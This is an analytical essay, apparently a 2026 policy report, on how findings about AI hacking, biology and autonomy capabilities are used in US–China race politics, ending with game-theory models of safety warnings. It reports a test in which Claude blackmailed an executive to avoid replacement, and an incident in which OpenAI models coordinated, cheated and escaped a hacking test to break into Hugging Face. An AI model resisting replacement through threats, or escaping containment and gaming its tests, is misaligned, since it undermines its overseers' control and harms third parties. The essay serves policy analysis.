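On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, published an article about AI in *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the country's internet regulator. His ministry runs foreign intelligence and the secret police. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in Chinese and English. He presented them as a sign that AI was making it much more efficient to find flaws, write malware, and turn both into weapons.

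Chen wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly, link them into a path of attack and complete complex hacking tasks automatically. He argued that this put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk because it made attacks cheaper and easier. Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen also did not discuss China's own hacking, which Beijing routinely denies.

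Chen makes the argument from the threat from the Chinese side. In June Amodei had asked Americans to imagine what China would have done with Mythos, and Chen asked Chinese readers to worry about what others could do with it. Both relied on the model's abilities and on an assumption about how the rival would use them. Chen's article is also the best evidence so far that findings about American models reach the Chinese leadership as signs of a threat.

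His main concern, however, was political security, which he put first in a list of six risks. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes his fear that "hostile forces" would use fake images, automated accounts and machine-written text to spread rumours and set people against each other. He also warned about spying, data leaks, military uses of AI and foreign technology controls. His article was not mainly a response to American hacking models, though the headlines about Mythos could give that impression.

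China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) lists what Chen wanted the government to do:

- It should coordinate its departments better and carry out stronger security reviews.
- It should set up a platform to supervise AI security, monitor risks and give early warnings.
- It should move faster on laws covering AI research, development, use and oversight.
- It should support more research into AI's basic principles and key technologies, including computing chips and software.

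Most of these proposals would put Chinese AI under closer control. Only the last would clearly help China compete, and it continues an existing policy. In the English translation of the article in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and repeats President Xi Jinping's instructions to mobilise the whole country's resources and rely on Chinese technology. In April 2025, a year before Anthropic announced Mythos, Xi had told the Politburo to seize the initiative in AI. Chen wants innovation to drive development, with security as a "baseline requirement", so he does not present safety as a reason to stop.

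A day after the article appeared, China's internet regulator released a new version of its framework for governing AI. Martin reports that it covers robots and AI agents that act by themselves, and names "loss of control" as a core risk. The framework is only guidance, but China already requires AI services for the public to register and pass a government security review before launch. American labs mostly face no such compulsory check. This matters for the American argument against regulation, which assumes that China will not accept rules that slow it down. However, the review may have more to do with political content than with hacking, and it may not delay Chinese labs much.

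### Private worry and public rebukes

Several weeks before Chen's article, anonymous sources described Chinese officials' anxiety about Mythos. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* summarises a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said officials in Beijing saw such models as possible offensive weapons and wondered why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasted this anxiety with China's public campaign for cheap, open AI. The accounts seem to rest on the same few unnamed people, but they are more believable because Chen named Mythos in September.

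The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* adds that Beijing had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic or other American developers, because it wanted a friendly atmosphere before Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. It was drafting countermeasures in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies, including sanctions and placing American AI firms on a list of restricted entities. So Beijing was preparing for possible action by the American government, not simply reacting to a model's test results.

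In public, Chinese officials and state media attacked Anthropic's motives:

- In June Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised an Anthropic policy paper of 14 May that urged Washington to take tougher measures to slow China's AI development. The state newspaper called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed", since the two countries were moving towards talks on AI.
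- In August a post by the state-linked account Yuyuantantian accused Anthropic of having caught "the American disease". Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes its complaint that the American idea of "control" would make China accept an order partly designed by American companies.
- In September the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called Amodei's essay about slowing down a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China.
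- On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about the essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global cooperation on AI.

Beijing seems to believe the findings but distrust the people who publish them. In these statements, as quoted, no one denies that American models can do what the tests found. Yuyuantantian complained in its post that the American government had "repeatedly retreated" from guarding AI's security boundaries, which sounds more like a call for stricter rules than a claim that the danger is invented.

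China has some grounds for that distrust. Associated Press' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei's essay called a Chinese lead in AI a "grave danger" and asked America to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei himself therefore connected slowing AI with holding China back. Someone who fears both reckless development and Chinese power could sincerely want a slower race that America still leads, but China has little reason to accept that offer.

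President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown on the same day as Guo, describing them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. The Global Times argued the opposite, that a slowdown would keep China behind. Both treated a safety proposal as a way for one country to gain an advantage over the other.

### Is this the security dilemma?

There is good evidence for the first half of a security dilemma, in which one side's protective step looks like a threat to the other. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos to give defenders a head start, and Chinese officials reportedly saw the model as a weapon that their rival had and they could not get. Keeping the model from China made misuse there harder, but it also left Chinese defenders without it, which the officials complained about.

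Project Glasswing should have eased some of that concern. Axios reports that Mythos found flaws in Linux, which runs on most of the world's servers, and in every major web browser. Chinese companies use the same software and benefit when its makers publish fixes. But this doesn't help them with software made in China, and they have to trust that the Americans reported every flaw instead of keeping some for spying, which a state security minister is unlikely to assume.

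The idea of a dilemma also fits poorly because it implies that both sides mainly want safety, when both governments want to lead in AI and both spy. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, that had used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Earlier in the year, leaked documents appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. An American hawk could reasonably argue that Beijing already had an offensive programme, so fear of Mythos did not drive it to start one.

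The evidence of a response in kind is weaker:

- **A general mobilisation.** ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) described security firms and elite state universities as "radically reshaping" both their defensive and offensive capabilities in response to a new generation of AI. If this is accurate, it is close to what the dilemma predicts. But the article is unsigned, and a strong claim about a change in national effort needs better support.
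- **A Chinese alternative to Mythos.** In late June Beijing's 360 Security launched a model that it presented as an alternative to Mythos. According to Constantin (2026), in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*, Sakana AI in Tokyo did the same. Japan is an American ally, so fear of America can hardly explain Sakana's launch. Both companies had an obvious commercial opportunity, because the export controls had just removed Anthropic's models from the market.
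- **Tighter control of Chinese models.** Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*, reported in July that officials had met Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss locking down access to their most advanced models. This does look like a response in kind, but to American restrictions more than to American test results. It also might slow the spread of dangerous abilities.

Washington's limits on foreign access to Anthropic's models may have helped Chinese AI more than any fear of Mythos has. Fortune (2026) argued in June that barring foreigners from these models could greatly increase the use of open models, including those from DeepSeek and Moonshot, because no government can easily cut off a model that people have already downloaded. A foreign company might then switch to a Chinese model to avoid losing access, even if it had never read a test report.

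None of this shows that China sped up development of its most advanced AI because of an American finding. Better evidence would be a budget that grew after April 2026, a transfer of scarce chips to hacking research, or a lab that shortened its tests. The Chinese government would keep most of that secret, so the lack of such evidence is only a weak reason to think China did not speed up. In public, the government expressed alarm, called for regulation and repeated its existing policy of self-reliance.

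Chinese engineers talk about a race, but the example that drew the most attention had little to do with test results. On 13 September, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes low-level code that makes models run faster, published a blog post about AI replacing his own work. He wrote that if he stopped, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Zhang (2026) translates the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, and several Chinese news outlets covered it sympathetically. Liu was describing competition between companies, and his argument would be the same if all of them were Chinese.

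Liu also had a political reason for staying at DeepSeek. He did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share advanced AI with everyone, and compared permanent control by Anthropic to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang finds the comparison abhorrent but links it to Amodei's sweeping accusations against China's political system. She thinks many Chinese technologists used to see Americans in the field as colleagues but are starting to believe that the Americans' only motive is hostility to China.

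Zhang relies on one viral post, the comments on it and her own conversations, so her account can't show how common this belief is. If it is common, better tests won't solve the problem it creates for American labs. Chinese researchers could accept every number in a report about Mythos and still conclude that they should build a rival to Anthropic, because they worry about who controls the model.

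## Are findings about biology and autonomy used in the same way as cyber findings?

Most of the findings that politicians cite in debates about the AI race concern hacking. Labs also publish findings about biology and autonomy, but these have usually led to different demands. One explanation is that governments can use hacking ability to spy and to repair their own networks, so evidence of it makes officials want to have it first. A large state can already hire the virologists it needs, so help with biological weapons mostly benefits small groups, and evidence of it leads to calls for safeguards. Evidence of autonomy can support either response, because a model that works alone for days is very valuable if it follows instructions and dangerous if it does not.

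If this explanation is right, we would expect people who cite biological findings to mostly ask for safeguards, but to argue for a race when the suspected users work for a rival state. We can check both predictions against a report Anthropic published in September 2026.

### What labs have reported about biology

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than its earlier models, including measures to stop it from helping with certain tasks in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called this a precaution. The model had done well enough in tests that the company could no longer rule out a dangerous level of help, but the company had not shown that the model provided that much help. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, though it said it lacked definitive evidence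 that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

These announcements were mainly about novices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its 2025 models were "well below the threshold" for meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous research. That is consistent with the earlier precaution, since a novice can benefit from advice that an expert doesn't need. Anthropic says it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

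The report, published on 10 September 2026, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support either medicine or weapons:

- One group sought help with a grant proposal to study how a mosquito-borne virus could become more harmful. The work was planned for a military institute. Claude's filters blocked the requests, though Claude later helped to edit some of the project's research documents.
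- A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The filters kept this work to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help.
- Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus.
- Two projects on venoms and toxins went ahead largely unimpeded, because the filters were designed to stop novices from making known weapons of mass casualty.

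Anthropic did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld the names of their countries and institutions. It also checked 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have harmful uses.

These cases are good evidence that researchers linked to rival states want American models and will evade restrictions to get them, but weak evidence about how much the models help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic itself said the cases did not show an imminent threat.

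### Who cited the biological findings, and for what

On the day the report came out, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained that the country was counting on companies to "voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. He wanted Congress to ban catastrophic uses of AI, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. The physician Céline Gounder used the report to point out gaps in AI safety rules, DNA screening and the rules for risky research (Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*). Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wanted the public to know that someone was reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks, according to Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*.

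Coverage preserved the caveats about intent better than it had preserved those about Mythos. Common Dreams and Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* both reported that Anthropic had not found a scientist with a harmful purpose. But the word "blocked" in that headline was misleading, as it was in Gounder's subtitle, which said that Anthropic had blocked "five concerning chats". Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but Claude had already given at least some help in all five cases. This mistake made the safeguards look better than they were and weakened the case for rules that the report might otherwise have supported.

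Other speakers exaggerated a different biological finding. On 3 September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says that AI had recently created new viruses, and that this demonstrated it could help develop weapons that might kill tens of millions of people. The release probably refers to research published in August, in which scientists used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria. CSIS reports that the researchers made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed experts, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory work. The research shows that AI can help design a working virus, but not that it can design one that would kill people.

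### DNA screening as the usual answer

The most common specific demand is DNA screening, in which companies that make synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require it. Leaders of American synthetic DNA companies also signed, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). A central argument was that AI is quickly reducing the need for specialist knowledge, Quartz (2026) reported.

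The letter came less than two months after OpenAI's leaders had attacked Anthropic's "fear-based marketing", so their agreement is notable. But the policy was easy for AI labs to support, because the rules would apply to DNA suppliers and would not limit how fast labs could train new models.

This probably also helps explain why a China hawk like Tom Cotton can support the policy. Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced a screening bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. A group that campaigns for AI safeguards endorsed it as a response to fears that AI makes dangerous sequences easier to design and obtain (Rocco, in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*). Cotton did not have to choose between safety and keeping ahead, and said the bill would "encourage American innovation to flourish" (Office of Sen. Tom Cotton).

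Two House committees held hearings on 17 December 2025 that show how differently lawmakers treated AI's risks in biology and in hacking. At one, a Democrat used Anthropic's report on Chinese hackers to criticize the sale of advanced chips to China. At the other, on AI and biology, the Republican chairman, John Joyce, said the government had to assess whether its safeguards and reporting systems were adequate (House Energy and Commerce Committee's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology*). The senior Democrat, Yvette Clarke, argued that the Trump administration's cuts had left the country less prepared for any pandemic, whether the virus was natural or made by AI (Clarke (2025), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*).

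The labs' findings gave supporters of screening a new reason for a policy they already wanted. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attribute screening's political momentum to sources including shared national security concerns, industry support and biosecurity incidents.

They did not make the government act quickly either. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter screening policy, 15 months after an executive order's deadline. According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, recipients of federal life science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover private labs or individuals without federal funding,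 so it probably would not apply to a terrorist. Bills in both chambers of Congress could close this gap.

### Does the explanation hold for biology?

The first prediction holds in these cases, since almost everyone who cited a biological finding asked for safeguards. The prediction about states fits less well. Anthropic linked the research to "state actors of concern" in its September report, but Casar, Gounder and Inglesby still asked for rules and reviews, and none of them argued in their quoted remarks that America needed to get ahead.

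This may be because Anthropic withheld the countries' names. Common Dreams, citing NBC News, noted that China, Iran and Russia are among the few places where Anthropic bars all use, but nobody could say which was involved. Anthropic's espionage report did name China, and within weeks speakers were using it to argue about chips. How a report is used may therefore depend as much on whether it names an opponent as on which ability it describes.

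Hacking models also help small groups, which is another problem for the claim about small groups. Anthropic writes in the September report that AI has reduced the gap between state hackers and individual operators, and describes lone criminals running attacks that would once have needed a skilled team. If help for small groups were enough to produce calls for safeguards, hacking findings should produce them just as reliably.

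A better explanation may be that a hacking model can protect its owner more directly than a biological one can. A bank can use a hacking model to find and repair its own flaws, so it has a reason to want the best one. A model that can help design a dangerous virus does not protect anyone from it until someone has developed, made and distributed a vaccine. Governments also have little legitimate use for biological weapons, so an American official could hardly boast about a model that makes plagues, as they can about one that breaks into networks. The United States gave up its offensive biological programme in 1969, and a treaty has banned biological weapons since 1975.

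People do use race arguments about biology in other contexts. In October 2026, Sheri Biggs, a Republican congresswoman from South Carolina, introduced three bills on Chinese technology with both civilian and military uses. The bills would cover biotechnology (Bergeson, 2026, *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology in U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology*). There is no sign that a lab's finding prompted them. Biotechnology also produces medicines and profits, so a country can want to lead in it without wanting biological weapons.

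Anthropic offers a clearer counterexample elsewhere in the September report. It says its own research found that a model trained on Claude's outputs can gain dangerous abilities in biology, even if few of those outputs are about biology. This is an argument from the threat, because the report describes Chinese labs copying Claude in this way.

### Time horizons and forecasts

A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. To calculate it, researchers measure how long each task takes human experts and how often the model succeeds, then fit a curve to the results and find the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed, say, 80% of the time. A model's horizon is longer at 50% than at 80%, so a reported horizon is hard to interpret without the success rate.

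Small differences in the growth rate lead to very different forecasts. Five doublings would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon on hacking tasks from 16 minutes to about eight and a half hours, roughly a working day. That would take more than three years at AISI's older estimate of one doubling every 8 months, but just under two at its newer estimate of 4.7 months. Neither forecast extends to all work, because the hacking tasks are well defined and have answers that a computer can check.

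The best-known forecast to use time horizons is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published in April 2025. *AI 2027* extends the trend to estimate when AI could replace the best programmers, then describes how such a system might speed up AI research. In the story, an American company is only a few months ahead of China when it finds signs that its model can't be trusted. In one ending, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills almost everyone, while in the other, the company slows down and humans survive.

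The scenario was intended as a warning, and in May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read it. When asked whether the United States might have to pause, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. He clearly understood the danger, but he thought about it as a race, as the scenario's plot encourages readers to do.

### When AI speeds up AI research

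Some newer evidence measures AI research directly. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate in October was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

These numbers do not mean that research at OpenAI goes 46% faster. If all research consisted of such tasks and agents did 46% of the work instantly, with no checking needed, people would still have to do the other 54%, so research would go about 1.9 times as fast. The real gain could be lower, because people have to check results and some work is much harder to hand over. It could also be higher if agents make it possible to run experiments that nobody would otherwise have time for.

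This kind of finding gives unusually strong support to both sides of the argument about racing. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another and develops AI that doubles the speed of its research. By the time the other lab reaches the same point, the leader will have made twelve months of ordinary progress. The follower is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability has doubled. If each new model speeds up research further, the gap keeps growing. This is the best reason to think that the first lab to develop such AI wins the race, and it does not apply to most other technologies.

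The same example also supports slowing down. If a lab makes a year of progress in six months, its safety researchers have half as long to understand each new level of ability, and they may be relying on AI for more of their own work, including checks on other AI. The lab could then win the race with a system it doesn't understand.

The argument for racing assumes that the follower can't copy the leader. If Chinese labs can train on an American model's outputs or steal the model, the leader's extra progress will help them too. Slowing down works only if the lab uses the extra time well and others don't use it to overtake. OpenAI's figures can't show whether either argument's assumptions are true.

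American politicians have raised AI that automates its own research as both a strategic risk and a safety concern. At a House hearing in June 2025, Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, asked about the strategic surprise that could result if AI automated its own research. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, praised the question but complained about the hearing's "obsession with 'beat China'". In a letter to Anthropic that his office published in 2026, Rep. Greg Casar asked whether the company would keep pursuing AI that improves itself without first having guardrails to prevent further security incidents. More than 1,100 AI company employees asked the government in July to support tools for pacing automated AI development.

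### The blackmail test in Congress

At the June 2025 hearing, titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead", Neal Dunn, a Republican from Florida, asked about a test in which Claude had tried to blackmail someone. Anthropic had placed the model in a fictional company, where it learned that it would be replaced and came across an executive's secret. In many runs, it threatened to reveal the secret to avoid being replaced. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

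Anthropic had designed the situation to leave the model few other options, and said it had not seen this behaviour in real use. The test therefore shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would happen. Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, told Dunn that safety testing could help reduce the risk, and Dunn replied that he wasn't sure he felt a lot better.

Dunn's question did not turn the hearing against the idea of staying ahead of China. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat, had opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warning of a "rogue AI army", but the committee was still discussing why America had to lead. A member of Congress could consistently hold both views, because someone who thinks AI might become uncontrollable can want the most careful country to build it first. But that argument requires evidence that America is the most careful country, and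 the blackmail test was about American models.

### The July 2026 incident

A year later, Congress had a real example when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, there had been warnings weeks earlier, when models in training found ways to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models were in contact with each other again.

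Sanders and Casar made this incident the main evidence for their bill. They say in their release that more than 1,000 AI agents were involved and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. They also quote messages between the agents, including "We should obey collective". A few lines chosen from tens of thousands of messages cannot show that the agents had a common plan, but the break-in happened regardless of how the messages are interpreted.

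The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The usual objection is that China would keep developing advanced AI. In response, Sanders and Casar asked the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls, one of the hawks' favourite policies, to make a pause work by stopping anyone else from building superintelligence. A poll by Data for Progress, a progressive research group, found that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal.

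Others used the incident to argue for earlier tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, said that a misaligned model, one that does not behave as its makers intend, could cause harm during training or internal tests, so a check just before release would come too late. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* also reports that some outside testers were getting days instead of weeks to study new models, while American labs hurried to bring them to market. The shorter testing time comes closer to evidence of racing than most speeches do, although the testers did not blame it on a finding or on China.

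The July incident, in which models broke into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on a test, is hard to use in an argument that relies on having a lead in AI. The hacking was impressive, but the models' owner cannot claim to control them. That may be why the best-known political response was a call for a pause, whereas the Treasury Secretary celebrated the Mythos results. Both cases involved hacking, so the type of ability alone cannot explain the different responses. The models attacked Hugging Face without being told to, whereas people had instructed Mythos to attack in its tests.

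Some speakers combine all three kinds of finding. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a 10 June essay in which Dario Amodei asked for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic again of using frightening scenarios as marketing, as David Sacks had already done.

### How the three compare

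| Capability | Most common argument | Clearest example | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | From the lead or from the threat | Bessent says that Mythos will help keep America ahead of China. | Warner cites Mythos in a call for compulsory testing. |
| Biology | For safeguards, often ones that leave AI development alone | Rival labs' leaders ask Congress for compulsory DNA screening. | Anthropic warns that copies of its models could gain dangerous biological abilities. |
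| Autonomy | For restraint | Sanders and Casar cite the July incident in a call for a pause. | Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, worries that China would not join a pause. |

The biology and autonomy rows are each based on fewer than ten political statements or campaigns, almost all of them American and several from Sanders and Casar. "Most common" therefore describes only these examples, and a few more speeches could change either row.

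## What do models of technology races predict when a lab publishes a warning?

Outsiders can rarely see whether a warning made a rival hurry, so researchers have also studied the question with game theory. They describe a few competitors, give each one choices and payoffs, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would want to change its own choice given what the others do. Such a model can show what someone has to assume to believe that publishing a warning is dangerous, but not how OpenAI reacted to Mythos.

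When a lab publishes a warning, its rivals learn that a technology is dangerous, which should make them more careful. The warning also suggests that the lab has made progress, which may make them hurry. Early models of AI races covered only news about progress and omitted news about danger, which is the main reason for publishing a warning.

### Knowing that a rival is close

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. It appeared in a journal in 2016, and several later models build on it.

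Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no safety work) to 1 (complete safety). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if a disaster occurs, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it finds losing as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability matters more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

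In one case, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. Neither team knows any capability, even its own, so each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 50.5%, but it then runs a 1% risk of disaster whenever it wins, which cancels the gain. Both teams therefore choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams start to take risks. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, so a team with capability 1.2 chooses 0.6 and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster is one in three.

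If the teams instead learn each other's capabilities, 1.2 and 1.0, the weaker team would give up safety entirely for a chance of winning, because it gains nothing from its rival's success. That would give it a score of 1.0. To stay ahead, the leader needs a score of at least 1.0, so its safety can be at most 0.2. The chance of disaster doubles from 40% to 80%, although neither team has become more capable. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap between the top two teams divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

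Learning a rival's true position can also make a race safer. If the leader at 1.2 discovers that its rival is only at 0.2, it can choose complete safety without falling behind, and the chance of disaster falls from 40% to zero. For this leader, public knowledge is safer whenever the gap is more than 0.6. But across all possible pairs of teams, public knowledge adds more danger in close races than it removes in lopsided ones.

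The table gives the average chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with the same enmity and range of capabilities.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. The size of the hazard depends heavily on the setting. With five teams, revealing everyone's capability adds only half a percentage point to the chance of disaster, because competition has already removed most of the safety. Revealing capabilities can also lower the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if capabilities are public.

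A lab that publishes a test result moves its rivals towards the last row of the table. But in this model every team already knows exactly how dangerous it is to skimp on safety, and there are no outside defenders who could prevent a disaster. So nobody can learn caution from a warning or use it to prepare. A warning can only change how the teams see their positions in the race, which means the model includes the main harm from publishing but not the main benefit.

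### When the better competitor can lose

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model two states compete to build a dangerous military technology, and each again trades safety for performance. State 1's chance of winning is

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

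where k is a state's capability minus its safety, and m is the decisiveness of the race, or how surely the better performer wins. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time at m = 1, 77% at m = 6 and 98% at m = 20. If m grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the earlier model.

"Decisive" here refers to whether a small lead is enough to win. This is narrower than its meaning in political speeches, where a senator who says that AI will decide the century is talking about how much the winner gains.

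When decisiveness is close to zero, cutting corners gives almost no advantage, so states are careful whatever they know about each other. At moderate levels, the race is most dangerous if each state knows only its own capability, and at high levels it is most dangerous if capabilities are public. In one simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public capabilities became the most dangerous case at a decisiveness of m = 6. At that level, a state that trails by 0.2 in capability still wins almost a quarter of the time, so in this simulation publicity could be harmful even when the outcome of the race was far from certain.

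The switch happens because the danger comes from different states in each case. With public knowledge, it comes from states that know they are close. They cut safety sharply if a tiny lead guarantees victory, but restore it quickly as luck matters more. With private knowledge, it comes largely from weak states that gamble because they suspect they are behind, and these states respond more slowly as a lead becomes less decisive. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a state that does not know even its own capability is never more reckless than one that does.

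Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme without proving its claims, and the United States, which believed it was far behind, built missiles rapidly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. The launch of the satellite Sputnik, by contrast, publicly proved that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and it also made the Americans hurry. These cases show that both secrecy and openness can precede a race. They are weaker evidence for the model's main prediction, about states sacrificing safety, because the states mostly just spent and built faster.

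In the model, both states know how decisive the race is. In practice they have to guess, and Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress may raise the risk. Their example, media excitement about language models in the early 2020s, now looks less like unfounded hype, but the warning still applies to arms race rhetoric. If officials become convinced that a lead of a few months would be decisive, they will react to a published finding accordingly, even if they are wrong.

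Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing lab may still test or release a dangerous model. They define overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's safety and the loser's. If the winner chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the loser 0.5, the chance of disaster is 10% when only the winner's safety counts but 30% when both count equally.

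When states share responsibility for safety, each gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it is tempted to leave safety to the other. If neither state knows its own or the other's capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' safety counts equally, each state's safety falls to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's counted, unless it was already at the maximum. Weaker states have a new reason to be careful, because their safety matters even if they lose, but the overall risk rises. A leading lab's own caution is therefore not enough. The lab has a reason to publish methods for testing and containing dangerous models, and less reason to publish how far ahead it is.

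### A warning that also signals progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the decision to publish as part of a game between two labs, A and B, in which a warning has a real benefit. Lab A tests a model and may find evidence of danger that outsiders can verify. The lab also knows whether it has reached a technical milestone that gives it a valuable lead, which B could still close.

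If A publishes its evidence, defenders such as software companies respond automatically, which makes an accident less likely. B sees the warning but can't tell whether A has reached the milestone. B then either keeps its planned schedule or brings its next research investment forward. Ding calls the second option pursuit.

B can infer something about A's progress because advanced models are more often dangerous. In Ding's numerical example, 20% of projects produce evidence of danger. Of those, 70% have reached the milestone, compared with 10% of the rest.

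B's decision depends on four quantities. Pursuit brings it a gain of v_H if A has reached the milestone and a smaller gain of v_L if not. It always costs c, and once B knows that the danger is real it costs a further h, because hurrying is then riskier. If B thinks there is a probability p that A has reached the milestone, its expected profit from pursuit after a warning is

p × v_H + (1 − p) × v_L − c − h

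B breaks even when this equals zero. Solving for p gives the threshold

u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

and B pursues only if its estimate is at least that high. In the example v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and c and h are both 3, so u = 6/10 = 0.6. If A published every dangerous finding, B would be 70% sure of A's progress after a warning and would always pursue. Without any news, B would stick to its schedule.

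The threshold shows how the danger a warning describes can outweigh the progress it reveals. A more frightening finding raises h, which raises u and makes pursuit less attractive. A more valuable prize raises v_H and has the opposite effect.

### Why advanced labs stay silent more often

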